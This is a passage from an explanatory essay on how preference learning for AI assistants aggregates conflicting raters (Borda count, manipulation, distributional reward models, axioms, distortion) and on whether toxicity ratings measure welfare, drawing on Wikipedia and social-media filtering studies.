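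The researchers give the example of a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the model learns to give information about the grant low scores. This is slightly more convenient for most applicants but seriously harms the few who need the money.

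### The Borda theorem

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, gave his name to a rule under which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. For comparisons, the Borda count of a response is the average probability that a random rater prefers it to a response from the same set:

B(a) = (1/n) Σ_c p(a, c)

Here n is the number of responses, p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c, and p(a, a) counts as 0.5. According to the theorem, the learned scores rank the responses by Borda count, so r(a) > r(b) exactly when B(a) > B(b).

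The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often. It also assumes that the model can give each response any score, regardless of the other responses' scores. Finally, the loss must have a minimum, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees.

The proof starts from that lowest point, where a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Ignoring the penalty, differentiating the loss with respect to r(a) gives

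Σ_c [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0

The predicted shares for each response therefore add up to the same total as the real ones, even if individual predictions are wrong. Dividing by n gives

B(a) = (1/n) Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c))

The right-hand side applies the same function to each response's score, and that function always increases with the score. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, and vice versa. The penalty adds another term that increases with the score, so the conclusion still holds.

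*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to preference models with hidden context.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose a user invites a chat assistant to join in banter that contains a reclaimed slur. In reply X the assistant refuses, in Y it joins in without the slur, and in Z it repeats the slur. R1, R2 and R3, who make up 60 per cent of the invented pool, consider X the least harmful, then Y, then Z. R4 and R5 consider Y the least harmful, then Z, then X, because they find it insulting when software treats their own language as abuse.

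With only X and Y in the set, X wins by 60 per cent to 40. With Z added, the Borda counts are:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: refuses | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Y: joins in without the slur | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Z: repeats the slur | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Y now wins, although most raters still prefer X to Y. If we set X's score to 0, the lowest loss gives Y a score of 0.31 and Z a score of −1.24. These scores produce the following predictions:

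| Preference | Share of raters | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| X over Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three shares. If X does equally well against Y and Z, the formula must give Y and Z the same score, yet everyone prefers Y to Z. The fitted model matches each response's total but gets the individual pairs wrong.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of preferences, with colours instead of replies, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. But Y has an advantage, because it is nobody's last choice, while X is the last choice of two raters in five. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broad acceptability, which may suit a general-purpose assistant, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. However, a developer who wanted the majority's favourite would not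 get it in this case.

Further training can magnify a small lead. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, it multiplies the odds of Y relative to X by e^(*kd*), where *d* is the score difference and *k* sets how strongly training pushes the assistant towards higher reward. The difference of 0.31 multiplies the odds by about 1.4 when *k* is 1 and by more than 20 when *k* is 10.

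### The choice of responses to compare

The theorem also holds when some responses come up more often than others, provided the Borda count gives them correspondingly more weight. If z is the proportion of Z among the sampled replies, X's Borda count minus Y's is

0.1(1 − z) − 0.4z = 0.1 − 0.5z

X therefore wins if Z makes up less than a fifth of the sample, and Y wins if Z makes up more. A developer could reverse the ranking of X and Y just by generating more replies like Z.

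This could easily happen by accident, because language models often produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. Its effect depends on how similarity is measured. Software that compares wording might treat Y and Z as near-duplicates, although the slur is what the raters care about.

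Taking a majority vote on each comparison before training changes the voting rule again. A model trained only on majority labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. X beats both Y and Z, so it comes first, whereas training on the same five people's individual choices favours Y.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that preference learning respects majorities if a single person judges each comparison. The proof presumably needs further conditions, because if one randomly chosen rater judged each of the three pairs here, X would come first 36 per cent of the time, Y would come first 40 per cent of the time, and all three would tie otherwise.

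### Strength of feeling

R4 and R5 put X last. The Borda count is the same whether the refusal mildly annoys them or badly upsets them, because a comparison records which reply a rater prefers but not by how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method which receives only such comparisons can always rank responses by average utility, meaning how good each response is for people on average. They imagine two equal groups and two responses, one of which is worth 0 to everybody. In one case the other response is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of +1. In another case it is worth 1 and −3, an average of −1. The comparisons are identical in both cases, since half the people prefer each response, yet the better response on average is different. (Such averages assume that we can compare utilities between people, which is itself open to dispute.)

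Preference learning can rank responses in the wrong order even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. In another of their examples, 60 per cent of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90 per cent value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A majority prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, but the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so preference learning ranks b first.

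The Borda order matches the order of average utility if raters differ only by random errors that follow the same distribution for every response, and positive and negative errors balance. Careless raters may fit this description, but R4 and R5 don't, because they disagree with the others about a particular kind of reply.

Ignoring strength of feeling also has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that if a rule gave full weight to extreme utilities, a small group with extreme preferences could decide the outcome, which might be dangerous.

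### Raters who misreport

Under the Borda rule, raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving false answers. R1, R2 and R3 want X to win, and Y is its main rival. If all three claim that Y is more harmful than Z, Y's count falls from 0.63 to 0.43 and X wins with 0.57, although two of them would be enough to change the result.

R4 and R5, who already rank X last, can retaliate by claiming to prefer Z to Y. This raises Z's count to 0.63, so Z wins, an outcome they honestly prefer to X winning. The model would then rank the reply with the slur first, even though all five raters sincerely consider Y less harmful than Z.

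This risk is greater among users who give feedback on a product they care about than among paid crowdworkers, who rarely know which other comparisons the developer collects. An organised group of users could have both the motive and the numbers to manipulate the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses rules that remove the incentive to lie, such as random dictatorship, which follows the ranking of one randomly chosen person. In the example, it would produce X 60 per cent of the time and Y 40 per cent. The paper also cites a method that takes the median of several fitted models and is approximately proof against manipulation.

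### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, it predicts an average μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b becomes

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents disagreement or other hidden context, and more data won't necessarily make it disappear.

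Giving each reply a spread as well as an average can solve the puzzle of the three replies. Suppose X has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 10, while Y has an average of 1 and Z an average of 0, both with standard deviations of 0.1. The formula predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer X to Y, 62 per cent prefer X to Z and practically all prefer Y to Z. These predictions are close to the true figures of 60, 60 and 100 per cent, and X's large spread correctly identifies it as the divisive reply.

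The developer still has to decide how to use the spread. Ranking by the average puts X first. A cautious developer might rank by a score near the bottom of each range, which puts Y first, Z second and X last. This is R4's and R5's ranking, so the cautious rule gives the minority something like a veto.

The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harm comparisons. A model trained on both sets could infer from the user's message which standard applied, because most of the harmlessness data contained attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the original standard, its labels matched the human ones 63 per cent of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers.

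They then trained versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. The remaining share is the model's estimate of the effect of hidden context.

| Training data | r², average and spread | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

As expected, r² was lowest for the mixed data. The two versions differ widely, so r² is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure of disagreement.

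Because its training data was mixed, an ordinary preference model sometimes scored a helpful but unsafe answer above a safe one when a message was designed to get around an assistant's safety training. Ranking by a score near the bottom of the predicted range made this less common, and with the categorical version the rate fell by almost half. Accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary requests dropped by only about two percentage points. Ranking by the new models' average scores was no safer than ranking by ordinary scores, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range.

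In this 2023 test, the researchers deliberately strengthened the conflict, which was between two standards rather than between groups of people. They measured the preference model's scores, not the behaviour of an assistant trained on those scores. Halpern and colleagues describe later work that uses several preference models instead of one to represent disagreement.

### How closely real models fit the theorem

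A real preference model doesn't meet the assumption that every response can have any score, because it calculates all its scores from the text with one set of weights. A change that raises one response's score therefore also affects the scores of similar responses. The model has to work this way to be useful, because developers need scores for responses, prompts and people that their data don't cover. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that such differences between preference models and elections affect how established results about voting carry over.

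The assumption about the set of responses often fails too. Anthropic's comparisons included no third reply to the same message that could affect whether X or Y ranked higher. A similar effect could still arise across conversations if the model learned general scores for refusals, friendly answers and slurs. OpenAI's rankings of several responses to each prompt match the theorem's setting more closely.

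Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments suggest when the theorem predicts a preference model's scores well. In an artificial test where each response was a number between 0 and 1, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. In Anthropic's original data, however, the user's message revealed much of the supposedly hidden context. A preference model can adapt to disagreement if the text shows which standard applies, but banter that includes a slur seldom shows who will judge it.

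### When everyone agrees and the model does not

Generalising from limited data can also lead a preference model to reverse a unanimous preference, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. The Borda count does not have this fault, because a response that every rater prefers to another always gets the higher count.

They studied models that describe each response by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and calculate its score as a weighted sum of them. In a small example adapted from their proof, response a has the features (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0). Most raters give both features a weight of 1, so they score the responses 3, 2 and 0. The others give the first feature a weight of −1 and ignore the second, so their scores are −2, −1 and 0. The two groups rank the responses in opposite orders, and the Bradley–Terry loss is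 lowest when b scores exactly halfway between a and c. This requires a positive weight for the first feature and a weight of zero for the second.

Ge and colleagues then add c′, a near-copy of c with the features (−0.01, 0.02), along with near-copies of a and b so that the weights barely change. Both groups score c′ at 0.01, just above c, but the model ignores the second feature, so it scores c′ below c.

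The same models can fail a second test, pairwise majority consistency. If a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can produce that ranking, it should do so. In the example of the three replies, X over Y over Z is such a ranking, so the Borda count fails this test even when no features are involved. Training on majority labels makes Ge and colleagues' models pass this test, but they can still reverse unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues designed a version of the Copeland rule that passes both tests. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods.

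A more flexible model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that a model can still go against unanimous preferences when its score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network. They explain that the model uses most of its flexibility to fit large or frequent differences between responses, leaving little for a small one. When the score is a weighted sum, they proved that the fault disappears under certain conditions if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly. Developers could therefore try to prevent it by choosing more varied comparisons.

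Complete agreement is rare among many raters, but Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, as voters. Two or three principles will often agree, and even then a model could give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. Their proofs show that this can happen but don't measure how often it does in the much larger models that companies use. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical training method that violated both tests less often than Bradley–Terry did on artificial and real preference data, though only for weighted sums.

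### How much average utility is at stake

A developer may care less about such tests than about how well the assistant serves people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far a training method can fall short of the best achievable average utility. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of that best average to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the average utility that was possible.

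In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses between responses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula. A number β describes how consistently people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99 per cent of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

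For β = 5, D is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only 39 per cent of the highest possible average utility. For the Borda rule, the researchers could prove only that distortion is at most D², or about 6.4 here.

The guarantee weakens as people become more consistent. Someone with a slight preference sometimes picks the other response, and how often they do so indicates how strong their preference is. If people always pick the response they prefer, as the five raters do in the example, this information is lost.

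Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, D. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time, rather than giving each response a score. In the example of the three replies, it would always produce X, because X beats each of the others. X may be worse than Y if R4 and R5 feel strongly, since the guarantee concerns the worst case over all possible populations, not each individual case.

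The gap between the methods widens when developers keep an assistant close to the model they started from, as they usually do. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of ordinary preference training can grow exponentially with β when most comparisons involve a response that the assistant hardly ever produces. The scores fit those comparisons well but may wrongly rank the other responses, which are the ones the assistant has to choose among. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the problem is as severe when the compared responses come from the starting model itself.

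### Other rules and their costs

In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to handle conflicting feedback. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that the theory cannot supply a perfect rule. A rule for ranking three or more options should respect unanimous preferences and should not let options outside a pair affect the ranking within it. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship can always do both, whatever the voters' preferences. The Borda count does not meet the second requirement, which is why adding Z could change the order of X and Y.

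Relying on majorities for each pair creates a different problem, because majority preferences can run in a circle. If a third of raters rank X over Y over Z, a third Y over Z over X and a third Z over X over Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. Nash learning would produce an equal mixture of all three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that such circles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows. This must depend on how varied the raters' preferences are, since adding raters to the five-person example in the same proportions would never create a circle.

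Developers can also avoid choosing a single ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method that trains a small set of preference models whose combined choices match the raters' vote shares. For the three replies, only one combination of consistent rankings fits those shares: 60 per cent of the weight on X over Y over Z, and 40 per cent on Y over Z over X. Developers can therefore recover both groups' rankings from the comparisons without knowing who made which choice. With more replies, several combinations may fit equally well.

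Rater IDs, which show who made each judgement, would make such groups easier to find. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the different types of preference in a population, while one is not. But according to *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), public preference datasets usually don't include both rater IDs and several people's judgements of the same pair.

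Chhan and colleagues used this information to weight raters by their estimated reliability before training the preference model. In tests with simulated raters and robots, the resulting labels were usually more accurate than majority votes, particularly when some raters made many more errors than others. The method can also detect a minority that consistently disagrees, but it assumes that most raters share the correct goal. It would therefore identify R4 and R5 as a group and train the main model to follow the other three.

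## What a combined harm rating says about welfare

A developer who deletes the comments with the highest vote shares may believe that this removes the comments that hurt people most. That treats the vote share as a measure of lost welfare. We can write the total harm of a comment x as

H(x) = Σ_k L_k(x)

Here L_k(x) is the welfare that person k loses because of the comment, and the sum covers everyone it affects. L_k(x) is negative for people who benefit. The vote share is also a sum over people:

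V(x) = (1/n) Σ_j y_j(x)

This sum covers only the n raters, and y_j(x) is 1 if rater j called the comment toxic and 0 otherwise. The argument that V does not measure H has five premises:

1. A rating is a judgement about a text, not an observed effect on anyone.
2. Raters are seldom the people whom the text affects.
3. Counting answers ignores how strongly people feel.
4. One person's "very toxic" may stand for a different loss from another's.
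5. Harm ratings leave out what a text does for its author and readers.

Any of these could make V and H rank two comments differently. But each faces a reasonable objection, and V could still be a useful guide to H if the errors are small.

### The cost of reading an offensive post

R4 called the coded insult (C) toxic, but the dataset doesn't record how the comment affected R4, who may have recognised the insult without being hurt by it.

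Offence is unpleasant, so a rater who reports being offended is reporting a loss of welfare, but a yes doesn't show how large the loss was. This reasoning applies only to raters who report their own offence. Others may be guessing how other readers would react, applying a rule or forecasting damage.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tried to put a dollar value on the harm from toxic content. They had 4,120 American adults copy out practice posts, then asked how much pay each would want for copying out 100 more. Typical demands were around $13. Participants who had just copied a statement of hatred towards Black people asked for $0.62 more on average than those who had copied the same statement about Mondays instead. Participants who had copied an obscene insult asked for only $0.03 more than those who had copied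 a polite version of it.

Perspective scored the two posts in the opposite order, giving the obscene insult 0.98 and the hateful statement 0.80. Participants also found the obscene insult more entertaining than its polite version. In this small test, the post with the higher score was not the one that was worse for readers.

The test used only one post of each kind, and the gap between $0.62 and $0.03 could be due to chance. The $0.62 was not statistically significant when the researchers left out participants from a pilot study. The abstract of the 2025 draft mentioned welfare, but that of the May 2026 revision does not.

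### Raters and the people affected

An insult on a Wikipedia discussion page affects the editor who receives it, while the raters are crowdworkers who see it later. A threat may also affect people who never read it, if someone carries it out.

However, people can often predict how others will react, especially when they know the audience. If R1, R2 and R3 called the banter (B) toxic because they expected it to offend the group it mentions, R4 and R5 show that this expectation may have been wrong.

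Ratings can mislead even when raters report their reactions accurately, if the raters differ from the audience. Suppose that nine out of ten readers of both B and C belong to R4 and R5's group and react as they do, while the rest react like R1. B then offends 10 per cent of readers and C offends 90 per cent, although their vote shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Weighting the raters to match the audience would correct this, but the same comment can reach different audiences, and datasets seldom record who read it.

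### How strongly people feel

A vote share gives a mild dislike the same weight as serious distress, as the Borda count does. Suppose that B costs R1, R2 and R3 one unit of welfare each, and C costs R4 and R5 ten units each:

| Item | Vote share | Losses | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: in-group banter with a reclaimed slur | 0.6 | 3 people × 1 unit | 3 |
| C: a coded insult | 0.4 | 2 people × 10 units | 20 |

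The vote share ranks B as worse, although C does almost seven times as much harm. The example would also work with a smaller gap, because C does more total harm whenever it harms R4 and R5 each more than 1.5 times as much as B harms each of the others.

Graded scales can recover some of this information. On a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), R1 to R3 might give B a 1, and R4 and R5 might give C a 4. The averages are 0.6 for B and 1.6 for C, which puts them in the right order. The scale still understates the gap, because raters can't give a score above 4.

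Averaging also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose instead that three of the five raters give B a 2 and two give C a 4, while everyone else gives 0. C has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.2. But if raters think a 2 is nearly as bad as a 4, we might count it as 3, and B would have the higher average, 1.8 to 1.6. The raters' answers are the same in both cases, so they can't show which spacing is right.

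The model that Kennedy and colleagues used for hate speech estimates the spacing between answers from the data. This is an improvement, but the unit of its scores is the log-odds that a rater picks a more hateful answer. A comment that scores two units higher is more likely to get severe ratings, but that difference doesn't necessarily correspond to a fixed amount of extra damage.

### One person's "very toxic" and another's

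Suppose every rater reports the strength of their own feelings perfectly, on a scale with equal steps. R1 and R4 may still use the scale differently. If one point from R1 stands for ten times as much distress as one point from R4, their scores are in different units, and adding them doesn't measure the total distress.

People may be similar enough for this not to matter much. We compare other people's feelings all the time, for example when a parent decides which of two crying children to comfort first. Clear descriptions of each point on the scale could also help raters use it in similar ways, although Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists had such descriptions and still used their scale very differently.

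If one rater consistently gives higher toxicity scores than another, that rater may have a stricter standard or may suffer more from the same comments. Statistical adjustment can't distinguish between these explanations. Removing the difference corrects for a stricter standard, but if the rater suffers more, it discards a real difference in welfare.

### What would justify adding ratings up

Economists have long argued about whether it makes sense to add up different people's utility. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi accepted that the simple view of social welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not survived criticism. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with any function that fits one's own ethical judgements. Harsanyi showed that a sum follows from assumptions that look much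 weaker.

His theorem concerns choices under risk. It assumes that each person's preferences between risky prospects follow the standard rules of expected utility, and that the preferences of someone who judges on behalf of society do too. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the judge must also be indifferent. The judge's ranking must then match a weighted sum of individual utilities:

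W = Σ_i w_i U_i

We can use risky choices to measure how strongly one person feels. Suppose R4 is indifferent between reading C and facing a one-in-five chance of reading the threat (A). Then C is a fifth as bad as A for R4. If R1 is indifferent between reading B and facing a one-in-50 chance of reading A, then B is a fiftieth as bad as A for R1.

These answers show that C hurts R4 ten times as much as B hurts R1 only if the threat is equally bad for both. It may well be worse for R4, since A mentions R4's group. The theorem does not determine how to choose the weights w_i, which is the problem of comparing one person with another. With the losses in the table above, a weight of 1 for R1 to R3 and w for R4 and R5 gives totals of 3 for B and 20w for C, so C is worse if w is above 0.15.

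Harsanyi separately proposed making the comparison by imagining an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any of the people concerned. In the invented example, this observer would expect to lose 0.6 units from B and 4 from C, and so would prefer B to appear. But the observer first has to judge what it would be like to be R1 reading B and R4 reading C, so the method already requires a comparison between people.

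The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure welfare. They describe choices under risk, so they depend on a person's attitude to risk as well as on how good or bad each outcome is. A very cautious rater might accept C to avoid even a tiny chance of A. Under Harsanyi's method, that rater's utilities would then make C look almost harmless.

Sen also distinguished comparing levels, such as whether R4 is worse off than R1, from comparing differences, such as whether C harms R4 more than B harms R1. Adding up harms requires comparable differences, while a rule that helps the worst-off person first requires comparable levels. Sen pointed out that rough comparisons are sometimes enough. If we know only that a unit for R4 is worth between half and twice a unit for R1, C does between 10 and 40 units of harm, which is always more than B's 3.

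A developer who treats the sum of harm ratings as a measure of welfare loss has to defend the assumptions that each rater's score is proportional to an actual loss, that one point represents the same loss for every rater, and that the raters represent the people affected.

If different raters judge different comments, they must also agree on what zero means. When the same five people judge every comment, a rater who adds one point to every score raises all the totals equally, so the order stays the same. When panels differ, that rater raises only the totals of the comments they saw, which can change the order.

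Finally, the developer has to accept that only the total matters. Twenty people who each lose one unit count the same as two who each lose ten. Anyone who gives priority to the worst-off would consider the second outcome worse.

### What a text does for people

A harm question also leaves out benefits. If the banter in B gives its author and two friends four units of welfare each, the total gain of 12 outweighs the loss of 3. Deleting B would then reduce welfare, but no answer to a question about toxicity would show this.

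Harm ratings were never meant to measure welfare on their own. A developer can collect ratings of benefits separately, as Ji and colleagues did with helpfulness, and then weigh the two. It is also debatable whether every benefit should count. Harsanyi himself later argued for excluding malicious preferences, such as a bully's enjoyment of someone else's humiliation. But that argument excludes only some benefits, and people's enjoyment of friendly banter would still count.

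How much the omission matters depends on how toxic texts affect people. Several studies have compared toxicity scores with later behaviour or reported well-being.

### Wikipedia editors who received toxic comments

Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, examined 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors. They counted a comment as toxic if Perspective gave it at least 0.8 for any of six attributes. For each editor who had received one, they compared the number of active days, meaning days with at least one edit, in the 100 days before and after. They then subtracted the corresponding change among similarly active editors who had received a non-toxic comment:

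Δ = (after toxic − before toxic) − (after non-toxic − before non-toxic)

| Wikipedia edition | Change in active days (Δ) | Editors who received a toxic comment |
|---|---|---|
| English | −1.21 | 36,332 |
| German | −0.55 | 10,346 |
| French | −1.85 | 2,239 |
| Spanish | −0.56 | 2,446 |
| Italian | −0.34 | 3,567 |
| Russian | −1.22 | 1,134 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Smirnov and colleagues warn against comparing languages, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in each. The average loss was small, but some editors left for good. Newcomers who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue.

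Editors on English Wikipedia became less active after receiving comments, and the drop was larger for comments with higher Perspective scores. Perspective was trained on ratings from crowdworkers who were not the editors receiving these comments, so this is good evidence for the objection that raters can judge effects on other people.

It is less clear that toxicity caused the drop. An April 2023 preprint of the study was titled *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, while the published title refers only to an association. A wider quarrel could have caused both the toxic comment and the editor's withdrawal. The non-toxic comments may also have included thanks and greetings as well as polite criticism, so criticism rather than rudeness may explain some of the difference. On the other hand, in a 2015 survey of Wikipedia editors, 20 per cent of those who had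 witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while.

The study supports using the score to predict lost editing days, which fits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity because that definition mentions people leaving a discussion. But lost editing days do not measure welfare. One editor may leave deeply upset, another may be glad of the free time, and a third may keep editing out of duty and suffer more than either.

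### Readers whose feeds lost toxic posts

People who only read toxic posts show almost the reverse pattern in behaviour. In the main part of their 2025 study, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had 742 people install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. For six weeks, it hid anything that the classifier Detoxify scored above 0.3, which was 7 per cent of posts and comments.

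People whose feeds were filtered spent 9 per cent less time on Facebook and 7 per cent less on YouTube, with no significant change on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social networks and messaging sites. Their own posts became 30 per cent less toxic on Facebook and 25 per cent less toxic on Twitter, which suggests that toxicity spreads between users.

Time spent on a site may be a poor measure of how much people enjoy it, although simple economic reasoning treats it as one, because curiosity can hold people's attention without making them better off. In the copying test, participants who saw the hateful post were 9.4 percentage points more likely to open its comments than those who saw the version about Mondays, even though they asked for more pay to copy similar posts. The researchers also asked about well-being at the end of the field experiment and found no significant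 effect, but only about half of the participants answered, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A much larger experiment also links toxicity scores to what readers seek out. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian video platform that replaced personalised feeds with random posts for about two million users, while another six million kept their usual feeds. Users with random feeds saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts in a month, but they spent 35 per cent less time on the platform. When they did see a toxic post, they were 18 per cent more likely to share it.

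Kalra found that people who had previously seen the most toxic posts cut back the most, and reported spending more time on other apps. This suggests that the score picks out material that some users want. But the random feed also removed everything else the platform had chosen for them, so we can't attribute the 35 per cent drop to the loss of toxic posts.

### Anxiety, depression and loneliness

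A more recent experiment measured symptoms of anxiety and depression, which are much closer to welfare. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) asked participants about these symptoms before and after six weeks of using a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit. The extension hid posts and comments with a Perspective score above 0.33. For one comparison group it hid nothing, and for another it hid a similar amount of content at random.

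If we read a score as a vote share, this threshold would hide A, B and C from the invented table and leave only the bland remark. In the experiment, the threshold cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.8 per cent to almost zero.

People whose feeds were filtered reported worse mental health. Their combined symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups, with a margin of error of about 0.10. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 1.0 on a 27-point scale. The share of people above the usual screening threshold for moderate anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so the disruption of the feed does not explain the result.

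Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives. Filtering out toxic posts increased loneliness by 0.34 standard deviations. This estimate comes from only 342 survey responses, however, and falls to 0.21 when later surveys are included. Filtering harmed mental health more among people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The harm was close to zero among those who mainly used Reddit, where personal ties matter less. Most of the hidden political posts that took a clear side also favoured the reader's own party. Such posts may have been more like B than C, in that some readers valued them even though many raters would call them toxic.

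The finding strongly supports the fifth premise, since a developer who treated the scores as harm to readers would have got even the direction of the effect wrong for this group. But it needs confirmation, because the main analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, all of them in the United States and recruited for their use of social media on computers. Filtering did not make people more likely to drop out, but those who stayed may differ from other users.

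The experiment also left out the people whom the posts attacked. The researchers estimate that filtering cost each participant about $158 in lost quality of life over six weeks, but they warn against subtracting this from the benefits of moderation. They cite strong evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes, whose victims may never have seen the posts. The dollar figure again raises the problem of comparing people, because the researchers valued lost health at each participant's own income, so the same symptoms would presumably count for more in a richer person.

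The result also doesn't show how harm or benefit varies with the score. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.33, so a post that scored 0.9 may have affected readers more than one that scored 0.4, less, or in the opposite direction. To treat the score as a quantity of welfare, a developer would need to know that a score twice as high goes with an effect twice as large.

Two other recent experiments found no such harm to readers, but neither isolated the effect of toxicity. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five ranking methods that changed the order or content of their social media feeds for six months. Taken together, the methods slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties and had no detectable effect on well-being, though people reported somewhat worse experiences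 on the platforms.

Only one of the five methods moved toxic posts down the feed, and it also moved constructive posts up. The overall result could therefore hide an effect of toxicity in either direction. Three of the four researchers behind the mental-health study also worked on this one, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American users of the social network Bluesky. One group received a feed that showed fewer toxic posts and gave less prominence to people who post very often. These users enjoyed the platform as much as before. Enjoyment is a closer measure of welfare than time spent on the platform, but because the feed changed two things at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of reducing toxicity. Readers' enjoyment also doesn't measure the welfare of the people whom the missing posts attacked.
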